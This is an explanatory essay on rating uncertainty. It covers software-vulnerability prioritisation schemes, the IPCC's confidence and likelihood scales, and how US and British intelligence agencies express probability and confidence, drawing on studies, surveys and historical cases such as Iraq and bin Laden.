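The fourth answer comes from a small table that follows the worst-criterion rule, so irreversible harm to the public counts as high even if the organisation's own work is hardly affected. The tree ends in one of four instructions. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means fixing it sooner than normal and involving supervisors, while "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible and involving senior leaders.

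Koscinski and colleagues applied the tree to 600 Microsoft flaws, 13 of which were in CISA's catalogue. Five of those 13 got the lowest priority when they assumed that an attack would do little harm to the organisation and the public, and all 13 got the highest when they assumed high harm. They criticise how much the priority depends on this fourth question. The dependence is partly intentional, since the same flaw matters more to a hospital than to a hobby website, but it leaves an organisation that rates everything it does as essential with little help in choosing between flaws.

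The researchers also found that SSVC could place more than half of the 600 flaws in its top three levels, though it placed fewer than a tenth there when the answer to the fourth question was medium. Comparing these shares with the other systems' is unfair to SSVC, because it has only four levels and the researchers divided the other systems' scores into ten.

A more basic limit is that the first question covers only known attacks and attack methods. If neither of two flaws has a public method of attack yet, the tree can't distinguish one that attackers will probably exploit next week from one they probably never will.

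### How official bodies use the scores now

NIST used to add its own severity score to every flaw in its database, even when the organisation that submitted the flaw had already provided one. On 15 April 2026 it stopped doing this routinely and stopped trying to analyse every flaw. It now gives priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue, in software that the federal government uses and in software classed as critical, according to AlgeriaTech, a technology news site. NIST therefore considers known attacks and the importance of the software before it assesses severity.

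Martinuz and Ceravolo relied on scores from other providers for 62.8% of the flaws in their 2025 group, and another 17.6% had no usable CVSS score. Without the other providers' scores, the CVSS list would have included only one of the 40 flaws that were later exploited, instead of five.

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued a directive that sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix flaws. CISA (2026) lists four factors: whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain.

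Each factor has two possible answers. Tenable, a security company, explains that a table sorts the 16 combinations into five deadline tiers. If a flaw is in the catalogue and gives attackers total control, agencies have three days to fix it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. CISA publishes three of the answers for every flaw, and each agency must work out which of its own systems are exposed.

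The four factors include neither the CVSS base score nor the EPSS probability. An agency can apply the table without estimating anything, which makes the deadlines easy to check. But the catalogue question doesn't distinguish between flaws outside the catalogue, so until CISA lists flaw F, its deadline is no earlier than flaw E's, even though F has a 70% chance of exploitation and E has a 2% chance. FIRST, by contrast, urges organisations to use both EPSS and CISA's catalogue, according to SecurityBrief US.

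## Confidence and likelihood in IPCC reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change, rates its findings on two scales. Likelihood terms such as "very likely" give a probability, while confidence levels, from very low to very high, grade the evidence. Most alert levels leave out the quality of the evidence. The IPCC has published both ratings for about twenty years, so its reports show how well people cope with two scales, and even the reports' authors often mix them up.

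### From one common language to two scales

In the IPCC's first two assessment reports, each team of authors described uncertainty in its own way. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote guidance for the third report in 2000 to give the teams a common language. They expected later authors to keep improving it.

For the Fourth Assessment Report, the IPCC (2005) gave authors separate tables for confidence and likelihood. Confidence was for expert judgment about whether a model, analysis or statement was correct, and likelihood was for the probability of a well-defined outcome. But both tables used numbers, so authors could often use either one for the same judgment. "High confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, and "likely" meant a probability above 66%. If experts gave the statement "this glacier will vanish by 2100" an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, they were also giving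 the glacier an 80% chance of vanishing.

Another table described how much evidence there was and how much experts agreed. The IPCC's three working groups chose different tables, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*. The physical scientists mostly used likelihood. The group that studies the impacts of climate change combined confidence and likelihood, and the group that studies ways to limit it used evidence and agreement. The choices suited their material, since climate models produce probabilities and studies of government policy rarely do. But readers couldn't easily compare the certainty of findings in different volumes.

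The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's work in 2010. The council wanted all three IPCC working groups to use the evidence and agreement terms in their summaries, and to add probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence. It also asked authors to explain how they reached each rating and to print numbers beside the likelihood words. It told them not to use the confidence scale to give subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The IPCC responded by removing the odds from that scale.

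### The 2010 procedure

The guidance that resulted is Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. An author team works through it roughly as follows:

1. Rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency. Rate the agreement as low, medium or high.
2. Combine the two ratings into a confidence level.
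3. If the team can estimate a probability, and its confidence is high or very high, give a likelihood term or, better, a numerical range or a full probability distribution.

Evidence and agreement form a 3 by 3 grid. Confidence rises towards the corner with robust evidence and high agreement, but the cells have no fixed confidence levels, so authors have some freedom in between. "Medium confidence" can therefore describe a few studies that agree or many that conflict. Authors are supposed to make up for this by explaining their ratings in the chapter. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should give those two ratings without a confidence level.

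The wording also depends on how much the team knows about a quantity. If nobody can tell whether it will rise or fall, the team shouldn't assign confidence. If the direction or the rough size is known, the team assigns confidence where possible. Once the team can give a range, it can consider assigning a likelihood to it.

These are the likelihood terms, including three that the guidance lists as extras (marked with an asterisk):

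| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The likelihood ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is "likely" as well as "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy. They also warn authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, because the phrase means an estimated probability near 50%.

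A likelihood term with no confidence level beside it implies high or very high confidence. This keeps sentences short, but readers have to know the rule to understand what the omission means.

### The climate sensitivity finding

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The Fifth Assessment Report in 2013 described it as "likely in the range 1.5°C to 4.5°C with high confidence". Dethier's *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* discusses this finding.

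"Likely" means that the true value has at least a 66% chance of being between 1.5 and 4.5°C, which leaves up to a 34% chance that it is higher or lower. "High confidence" means that good evidence supports this probability, including evidence from ancient climates, recent warming, the effects of volcanic eruptions and climate models. High confidence doesn't make the range any more probable, and it doesn't mean scientists are nearly certain that the value is within it.

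Suppose the IPCC had merged the two ratings by multiplying them, with the 2005 odds for high confidence:

0.8 × 0.66 = 0.53

At 53%, the finding would sound "about as likely as not". That would be a mistake. The true value could be in the range even if the analysis were flawed, so 53% is at best a minimum.

A merged rating would also have hidden scientific progress. The IPCC's 1990, 1995 and 2001 reports all gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees for the long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. By 2013 scientists had done much more research, but the range was no narrower. They had better reasons for it, which a confidence level can show.

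In the same finding, the IPCC rated values below 1 degree as extremely unlikely, with high confidence, and values above 6 degrees as very unlikely, with medium confidence. Planners who worry about the worst case need to know that the estimate for extreme warming is less secure than the others. But under the IPCC's 2010 guidance, authors should give a probability for an outcome only when their confidence is high or very high, so a likelihood with medium confidence is awkward.

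### When doubts about the evidence change the likelihood

The IPCC's likelihood terms don't always match the probabilities that studies calculated. In the Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC estimated that humans had "likely" warmed the planet by 0.8 to 1.3 degrees by 2010–2019. Dethier compares this with the three studies behind it, whose ranges were 0.89 to 1.17, 0.92 to 1.30 and 0.94 to 1.22. Each study gave a 5–95% range, which would normally justify "very likely", and all three fit inside the IPCC's range. The IPCC used only "likely", presumably to allow for errors that the studies might share.

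This caution is sensible, but it puts doubts about the evidence into the likelihood term. Readers can't tell whether "likely" means the studies found a probability of about 66%, or they found 90% and the authors didn't fully trust that figure.

The studies also used different kinds of statistics. A 5–95% range in one study means the method would capture the true value in 90% of repeated uses. In another, it means the true value has a 90% probability of being in the range, given the evidence and some starting assumptions. Dethier reads IPCC likelihoods more modestly, as scores for how compatible a claim is with the evidence according to the best method available, rather than purely as long-run frequencies or purely as degrees of belief.

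### How authors used the scales in three special reports

The IPCC published special reports on 1.5 degrees of warming in 2018 and on land and the oceans in 2019. Their summaries for policymakers relied almost entirely on confidence levels:

| Special report | Confidence terms as a share of all uncertainty terms | Evidence and agreement terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 degrees of warming | 79.4% | 0% |
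| Land | 93.6% | 1.5% |
| Oceans and ice | 98.5% | 0.5% |

Many findings on land use or social policy have no probability attached, so the near absence of likelihood terms doesn't by itself show that authors misunderstood the scales. In the report on 1.5 degrees, a single chapter contained 71% of the likelihood terms. That chapter also had 42% of the report's authors with a background in the physical science group.

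Dropping the evidence and agreement terms from the summaries is harder to defend, because the InterAcademy Council had asked for them there. The terms were still common in the chapters, so authors had assessed evidence and agreement but reported only the merged level in the summaries. The summaries also left out most of the low-certainty findings in the chapters. Authors said in interviews that space was short and that governments would ask why they were being told about something so uncertain. As a result, a policymaker who reads only the summary sees mostly the firmest findings and may not realise how much is poorly understood.

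The interviews, with twelve authors and two members of the IPCC's Bureau, its elected scientific leadership, revealed more basic disagreements. Most interviewees treated the grid as a formula for turning evidence and agreement into confidence. Two thought that a confidence level also meant the authors were taking personal responsibility for the finding. Most thought likelihood reported the result of a model, which authors then had to judge separately, but one considered "very confident" and "very likely" equivalent in practice. Interviewees also admitted that "likely" was hard to avoid as an ordinary English word. The land report used it that way in stating that large shifts in crops and land use "will likely be necessary". Only two of the fourteen had worked on a physical science report, so the interviews provide little evidence about the group that uses likelihood most.

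### The survey of IPCC authors

In 2018, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues surveyed experts who were writing reports for the sixth assessment (*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, 2022). The survey was opened by 346 people, though many skipped questions. Of the physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with about half of the life scientists, social scientists and engineers. Only 16 physical scientists rated the guidance, so the 81% is imprecise.

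More than 200 experts assigned confidence levels to combinations of evidence and agreement. The levels they chose rose with both, as the IPCC guidance intends, but depended slightly more on evidence. When evidence and agreement were both low, 88% gave a confidence level, although the guidance tells authors not to in that case.

In the survey, the researchers also asked the experts what range of probabilities they would attach to a likelihood term paired with a confidence level. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it fell within the range in the guidance.

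| Phrase | Range in the guidance | Accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

The researchers marked strictly, counting an answer of "60% to 80%" for "likely" as wrong even though the guidance calls the boundaries fuzzy. But they marked every phrase the same way, so strictness can't explain why accuracy fell so much when "medium confidence" replaced "high confidence". With medium confidence, the experts' ranges moved towards 50% and became slightly wider. The experts apparently treated weaker evidence as a reason to make "likely" less probable and "very unlikely" more probable, although the two scales are meant to keep confidence and likelihood separate.

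One expert refused to use confidence levels at all, on the grounds that evidence and agreement can't "be squashed into a single confidence statement".

### Readers outside the IPCC

Members of the public also interpret the likelihood terms differently from the IPCC's guidance. Kause and colleagues review experiments in which people in several countries turned terms from IPCC reports into numbers. The results suggest that the terms are hard to standardise unless the numbers appear next to them. Readers tend to interpret the words in line with their existing beliefs, and they disagree more about "likely" than about "unlikely". Adding a confidence level can also change how probable an event seems.

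Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned authors that readers may interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how severe the consequences are. "Unlikely" might suggest one probability for a light shower and another for the collapse of an ice sheet. If so, severity affects how people read a scale designed to measure only likelihood.

Government delegates negotiate each summary line by line. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, describes some delegates cynically using the calibrated terms as a diplomatic tool when they question a summary's account of the facts. One author in the survey complained that people often use the uncertainty statements to dismiss the reports' findings entirely.

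### Whether confidence is just another probability

The risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn have criticised the IPCC for treating confidence as something other than probability. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, so an author who is highly confident that a statement is true is giving it a high probability. It's unclear why the IPCC tells people not to interpret confidence that way. The experts in the survey behaved much as one would expect from this argument, since someone who doubts an estimate of 90% has good reason to move towards 50%.

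Other philosophers answer that confidence measures something different from likelihood. Eric Winsberg treats a likelihood as a claim about probability, and confidence as a claim about that probability's resilience, or how well it would hold up against new evidence.

Two coins show the difference. One has landed heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses, and nobody has ever tossed the other. If every possible bias was equally plausible at the start, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. Now each coin lands heads in 8 out of 10 new tosses:

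- For the tested coin, the chance of heads becomes 5,009 ÷ 10,012, or 50.03%.
- For the untested coin, it becomes 9 ÷ 12, or 75%.

The same new evidence barely changes the probability for one coin and changes the other by half. A likelihood scale would have given both coins the same term, so readers could not have told from it which estimate was likely to change. This matters to a government that can postpone a decision, because waiting for more research is more useful when the probability could still change a lot.

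However, confidence can be expressed in numbers. In the coin example, the difference between the coins is a spread of possible biases, narrow for one and wide for the other. Aven and Renn's objection is therefore a strong argument against the claim that confidence can't be quantified, but a much weaker one against reporting it separately from likelihood. Where scientists can calculate a full distribution, it gives more information than a likelihood term and a confidence level together. For a finding about why a climate policy failed, there may be no sensible distribution to calculate, and a confidence level in words is the best that scientists can do.

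Another group of philosophers has proposed attaching confidence to the probability range, not to the outcome. The climate sensitivity finding shows why this is useful. The report stated, with high confidence, that there is at least a 66% chance that the value is between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees. There should therefore also be high confidence that the chance of a value above 6 degrees is at most 34%. But the report put that chance at no more than 10%, with medium confidence. If confidence is attached to the outcome, values above 6 degrees seem to have two confidence levels.

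There is no contradiction under the philosophers' proposal, because scientists have strong evidence that the probability is below about a third and fairly good evidence that it is below a tenth. Authors can raise their confidence by widening the range, or give a narrower range with less confidence. Kause and colleagues think their results conflict with this, since experts gave wider ranges for medium confidence than for high. But the two may be compatible, because an expert who reads "likely, medium confidence" may widen the range until they could defend it with more confidence.

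In 2017, Katharine Mach, who helped write the 2010 guidance, and three colleagues suggested the simpler change of dropping the confidence scale and replacing the evidence and agreement ratings with five levels of scientific understanding. Authors would have one fewer scale to confuse, but the new levels would still merge evidence and agreement.

### The sixth and seventh assessments

The IPCC kept the 2010 guidance for its Sixth Assessment Report, mainly so that authors could use a familiar system and readers could compare the report with the previous one. The inconsistencies that critics had found in the fifth report could therefore recur.

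The guidance was still in use when the IPCC began work on the Seventh Assessment Report. *Background material* (IPCC, 2026), which organisers prepared for two workshops in Reading, England, in February 2026, cites it to explain confidence levels, though the IPCC has not endorsed the document. The workshops aimed partly to recommend how systematic reviews, which use a set method to find and weigh all the studies on a question, could strengthen the assessment of uncertainty. The IPCC (2026) said the results would guide the next assessment's authors. Systematic reviews could make ratings of evidence more consistent, but they wouldn't settle whether "likely" is a model's result or the authors' judgment.

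Participants in a University of East Anglia workshop on the seventh assessment asked the IPCC to rewrite its uncertainty rules so that they work across disciplines. Any change would have to come soon to affect the whole report, because experts were already reviewing the first draft of the physical science volume between 10 August and 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026).

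## Confidence and likelihood in intelligence estimates

American intelligence analysts also rate likelihood and confidence separately. Their reports go to officials, including presidents deciding whether to send soldiers into another country. IPCC reports often put both ratings in one sentence, but American analysts have had to use separate sentences since 2015 because the combination confused their readers.

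### Kent's odds table

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the estimate, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the phrase, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

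Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to assign fixed odds to such words. They began with eleven phrases but cut the scale to five because they decided the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions. They reserved "possible" for important events whose chances nobody could estimate, and ruled that writers should never add an adjective to it.

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers wouldn't notice the precision anyway, and Kent admitted that this was true. The agencies didn't adopt his table at the time. They returned to the idea in the mid-2000s, partly because of the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. The current American scale appears in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called ICD 203, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

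| Kent's terms | ODNI's terms |
|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% |
| | Very likely: 80–95% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% |
| | Very unlikely: 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% |

ODNI's probability bands meet at their edges but don't overlap, so an event with a 97% chance is "almost certain" but not "likely". The IPCC's "likely" band would include it.

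Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, noted that the scale at Defence Intelligence, the British military's analysis service, had no term for a probability of 11% to 14%, or for 50%, so analysts had to describe even odds with a word that meant something else. The probability yardstick that British agencies now share also has gaps, for example between 35% and 40%. It includes "realistic possibility", the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban, for chances from 40% to just under 50%. British analysts can add a separate confidence rating of high, moderate or low, as American ones do.

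### What a confidence level rates

Under ODNI's directive, likelihood refers to an event, while confidence refers to the basis for a judgment about it. That basis includes the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analysts understand the topic. But ODNI doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence.

The National Intelligence University (NIU) reviewed the history of confidence levels in a paper the government released in 2024. Most agencies used the same three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the risk of deception. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default. After complaints from senior readers, the intelligence official Robert Cardillo ordered in 2013 that the president's daily brief state likelihood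 and confidence separately. ODNI extended the rule two years later, but NIU found that the confusion continued.

Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences may stop readers from combining the two ratings, but it can't help readers who don't know what "moderate confidence" is a rating of.

### High confidence about Iraq

In October 2002, US agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq still had programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and for missiles, and that it was enlarging some of them. The statement gave a confidence level but no likelihood. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, point out that it could have meant there was a 90% chance that Iraq was pursuing such weapons, or that most analysts agreed the chance was 60%. In the public debate, people called the case a "slam dunk". After the 2003 invasion, American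 forces searched for the weapons and didn't find them.

The estimate also gave a single confidence level to four programmes, although the evidence and the agreement among analysts differed from one programme to another. The State Department's analysts disputed the nuclear part. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, counted 42 paragraphs supporting the main judgment before a two-paragraph box containing the objection. Michael Morell, later the CIA's deputy director, thought the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask rigorously how confident they were, rather than reaching the wrong conclusion.

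Five years later, an estimate of Iran's nuclear programme opened by explaining the difference between likelihood and confidence, but its main judgments did not observe it. They used "confidence" 19 times to convey how probable something was, according to Friedman and Zeckhauser, and never gave both ratings for the same claim. One judgment, made with "moderate confidence", was that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme by mid-2007. A reader couldn't tell whether this left a 20% chance that it had, or a 60% chance.

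### Low confidence about COVID-19

In January 2025 the CIA said it assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one. This put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence doesn't allow in analysts' reports.

The CIA's judgment that a laboratory leak was "more likely" was vague, since the phrase could mean 51% or 90%. The agency had previously taken no side and still called both explanations plausible, so a small shift from even odds would have been enough to change its judgment. Some headlines reported that it now favoured a laboratory leak but left out its low confidence, so their readers did not learn how far the CIA leaned or how weak it thought the evidence was.

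### The odds on bin Laden

In the spring of 2011, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. According to *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014), the leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put it as high as 95%. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%, most people said about 80%, and a few said 40% or even 30%. These were likelihoods, but James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, called them percentages of confidence. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

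Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that someone who has to decide now can always reduce such a range to one number. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble. One urn has 40% red marbles and the other has 80%, and you can't tell which is which:

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6

Suppose you win by drawing a red marble from an urn that is equally likely to contain 40% or 80% red marbles. Your chance of winning is 60%, the same as if you knew that 60% of the marbles were red. If you thought the higher figure was twice as credible as the lower one, your chance would be 67%. Obama received estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. Weighting them equally gives 69%, well above Obama's own figure of 50%. "Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability" would give the lowest estimate less weight because it came from a team that was told to be sceptical.

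Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a mistake and cite an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. People will pay more to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. This implies that they think red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the second urn, which is impossible. A president can have good reason to fear a failed raid, but that fear belongs in the judgment of how bad a failure would be. If analysts also lower the probability because of it, they count the same fear twice.

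The averaging works only if the estimates rely on the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns about secret arms imports and moves to 30%, while the other learns about unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but if each knew what the other had learned, both would go above their own figures. If the two clues are independent, the calculation is as follows:

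1. A probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 0.0526.
2. The arms imports multiply the odds by 8.1, and the exercises multiply them by 12.7.
3. The combined odds are about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%.

In the bin Laden case, Morell said that everyone was looking at the same intelligence, so averaging was reasonable.

Taking the midpoint of a range also assumes that every value in it is equally plausible. "Possible" in Kent's sense could cover almost anything from 0 to 100%, but the midpoint of 50% would be far too high for most things that are merely possible. Readers usually know something that should shift the figure, such as how rarely countries invade one another.

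### When to wait for more information

A president deciding whether to act today or wait a month needs more than one number. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to also report an estimate's responsiveness, meaning how much it might change as new information arrives. They invented three situations in which the chance that bin Laden is in the compound is 70% today. The last two columns of the table assume that the president waits a month and then orders a raid if the estimate is 60% or more.

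| | Estimate in a month | Chance of raiding the wrong house | Chance of leaving bin Laden there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new to learn | 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely | 30% | 0% |
| Some new information | 80% (75% chance), 50% (20% chance) or 0% (5% chance) | 15% | 10% |
| Possibly decisive information | 100% (35% chance), 70% (50% chance) or 0% (15% chance) | 15% | 0% |

An immediate raid would have a 30% chance of hitting the wrong house in all three situations. Waiting gains nothing in the top row and a lot in the bottom row, provided bin Laden doesn't notice the surveillance and leave. The average future estimate is 70% in every row, because analysts who expect their estimate to rise should already have raised it.

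By the spring of 2011, officials had tried almost every way of learning who lived in the compound. Their confidence may have been only low or moderate in the usual sense, but waiting was unlikely to improve it. Obama ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. The outcome doesn't show who gave the best estimate, since bin Laden would also have been there about half the time if Obama's 50/50 estimate had been right.

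### Three things called confidence

In their later paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "confidence" mixes responsiveness with two other properties:

- **Reliability of available evidence:** how far a judgment depends on evidence about this case, as opposed to what the analyst assumed beforehand.
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how widely sensible estimates of the probability differ.
- **Responsiveness to new information:** how much further study could change the estimate within the time and budget available.

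A doctor can judge a disease very unlikely because it is rare or because the patient's tests were negative. The probability may be the same in both cases, but only the test results are reliable evidence about this patient. Climate scientists can have detailed simulations and still disagree widely because their models differ. Any estimate of the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 is highly speculative, but another month of study would hardly change it.

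All three properties were involved in 2007, when the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President Bush about a nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden was sure it was part of a weapons programme, but analysts couldn't find the other facilities a programme would need, so he could give the judgment only low confidence. Bush said his policy required an imminent threat, and decided not to attack. The analysts agreed with each other, and because the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, the government could keep gathering information with little risk. Israel destroyed the reactor later that year.

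NIU's example of a nonsensical statement is a low-confidence judgment that one country "almost certainly" will invade another tomorrow. Hayden's briefing had much the same form, but it made sense because his certainty came mostly from background knowledge and his low confidence described the evidence at the site. Whether such a pair of ratings makes sense depends on what the analyst means by confidence, and a single word can't show that.

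The arguments for one number and for three kinds of confidence are compatible because they concern different decisions. The number helps in deciding whether to act now, and responsiveness in deciding whether to wait. In 2014 Friedman and Zeckhauser thought that other statements of confidence should have little influence on decisions. They later gave reliability and agreement a role in whether a government can justify its action, much as a jury shouldn't convict someone on a hunch, however strong.

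### Testing the three meanings

Friedman and Zeckhauser ran an experiment with 223 people at the National War College, which trains mid-career military officers and civilian officials, to test whether professionals respond to these distinctions. Each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel because of a reported terrorist plot. They randomly varied the probability by 15 percentage points, for example by putting the chance that the hostages were in a compound at either 60% or 75%. They also varied whether there was little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether analysts disagreed, and whether further investigation could change the estimate.

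Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether leaders should act or gather more information, and whether acting would be ethically problematic or hard to defend in public. Each of the three kinds of confidence affected at least two of these answers. Higher probability, less disagreement and lower responsiveness increased support for acting. More reliable evidence did too, but that effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

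Responsiveness affected willingness to wait about twice as much as it affected any other answer. These are the average ratings for gathering more information first:

| | Further study could change the estimate | Further study probably wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Friedman and Zeckhauser had expected disagreement to matter most for the ethical and political questions, but it mattered most here. They call the pattern sensible, because people first ask whether waiting would teach them anything and then hesitate if the experts are divided. But the participants in the top right cell wanted more information even though they had read that it probably wouldn't change the estimate. They may just have been uncomfortable with disagreement.

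The second experiment tested whether people without training could give such ratings. A thousand people recruited online each answered ten questions from a list of twenty, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election. For each question, they gave a probability and then rated the three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5. All three ratings were the same in only 17% of cases, and they differed by at least three points in 25%.

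When judging Clinton's chances, people typically said they had unusually good evidence and were unlikely to change their minds, but that reasonable people could disagree. After the researchers adjusted for the probability and the other two ratings, 65% of the differences between questions were statistically significant. This shows that novices can tell the three ideas apart, but not that their ratings were accurate. Both experiments explained the three ideas in plain sentences, so they can't show how readers would interpret "moderate confidence" on its own.

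### How readers interpret the official terms

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia, what "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" meant in sentences from US intelligence reports. Participants gave a lowest, best and highest probability for each phrase. Some saw only the words. Others could click a link to ODNI's table, hover over the word to see its range, or read the range in brackets after the word.

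| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates within it |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Hover to see the range | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people given a link to the definitions clicked it, although the instructions mentioned it. A published table of definitions, like ODNI's, therefore does little for readers unless the numbers also appear in the sentence. "Unlikely" caused the most trouble, and answers varied more for negative phrases than for positive ones.

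The overlap measure gives low scores to narrow answers, even when they fall entirely within the official range. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60% to 70% scores only 40%, because that answer covers 10 of the 25 points in the official range of 55% to 80%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, called the measure unduly punitive and reanalysed the data. Their results still supported the original conclusion that the agencies' methods don't align what analysts mean with what readers understand.

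Analysts don't use the words uniformly either. Dhami describes a study in which 119 CIA analysts used 170 different phrases for probabilities, and another in which 61 Canadian and British analysts ranked the official terms in roughly the right order but gave them different numbers.

Numbers in brackets seem to help less with confidence. In related experiments about military operations, they improved people's reading of probability terms but not of confidence levels. Participants didn't correctly adjust the width of their estimates, or their decisions about the operation, to the analyst's confidence. When 510 people learned why the analyst was uncertain, their approval of the operation matched the confidence level better. These experiments examined how people use confidence, while the survey of IPCC authors showed more directly that a confidence level can distort how people read a likelihood.

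### Numbers and the objections to them

Friedman and Zeckhauser found that only 16 of 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994, or 4%, gave any probability in numbers. Another 70 discussed several outcomes without even a rough description of how likely each was.

The case for numbers is strongest for rare disasters. If "remote" means anything from 0 to 10%, a one in ten chance and a one in a million chance get the same word. A reader who follows the midpoint rule would treat both as 5%, which is far too high for something like a North Korean nuclear attack in the near future.

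Dhami reports that Canadian analysts found it hard to calculate a probability when their knowledge was incomplete, and worried that numbers would look more precise than they were. But analysts who choose between "likely" and "very likely" have already decided whether the probability is above 80%, and they can avoid false precision by giving a range. From 2004 to 2011, Alan Barnes had the Canadian intelligence unit he managed print a score out of ten after each probability word, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". By his own account, which Wintle and colleagues cite, the staff resisted at first but got used to the scores and paid more attention to their judgments. In 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages for likelihood and letters for confidence in the sources, and then dropped them.

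Canadian analysts also feared that managers would use the numbers to judge their performance, which is a reasonable fear if the scoring is crude. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe an analyst who thinks a dictator has a 60% chance of surviving the year and earns points equal to the probability she gave to whatever happens. If she reports 60%, she expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points. If she claims to be certain he will survive, she expects 0.6 points, so exaggerating raises her expected score.

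The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, removes the incentive to overstate certainty by penalising the square of the error. A forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely and says so has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Claiming the event is certain would raise the expected penalty to 0.4.

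## When one number is enough

One number is enough for people if the information it leaves out could not change what they do. This depends on their decision as much as on the hazard, so the same scale can serve one group well and mislead another.

### Heating an orchard

Meteorologists have used a simple model of such decisions since the early twentieth century. Suppose a frost would destroy £50,000 of an orchard's crop. Heaters would save £40,000 of it and cost £1,200 a night to run. The grower should light them when:

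probability × avoidable loss > cost of protection

The threshold is 1,200 ÷ 40,000, or 3%. At a 5% chance of frost, heating prevents an average loss of £2,000, but at 2% it prevents only £800. Taggart and Wilke's formula for the river town gives the same threshold if a miss costs the avoidable loss minus the cost of protection.

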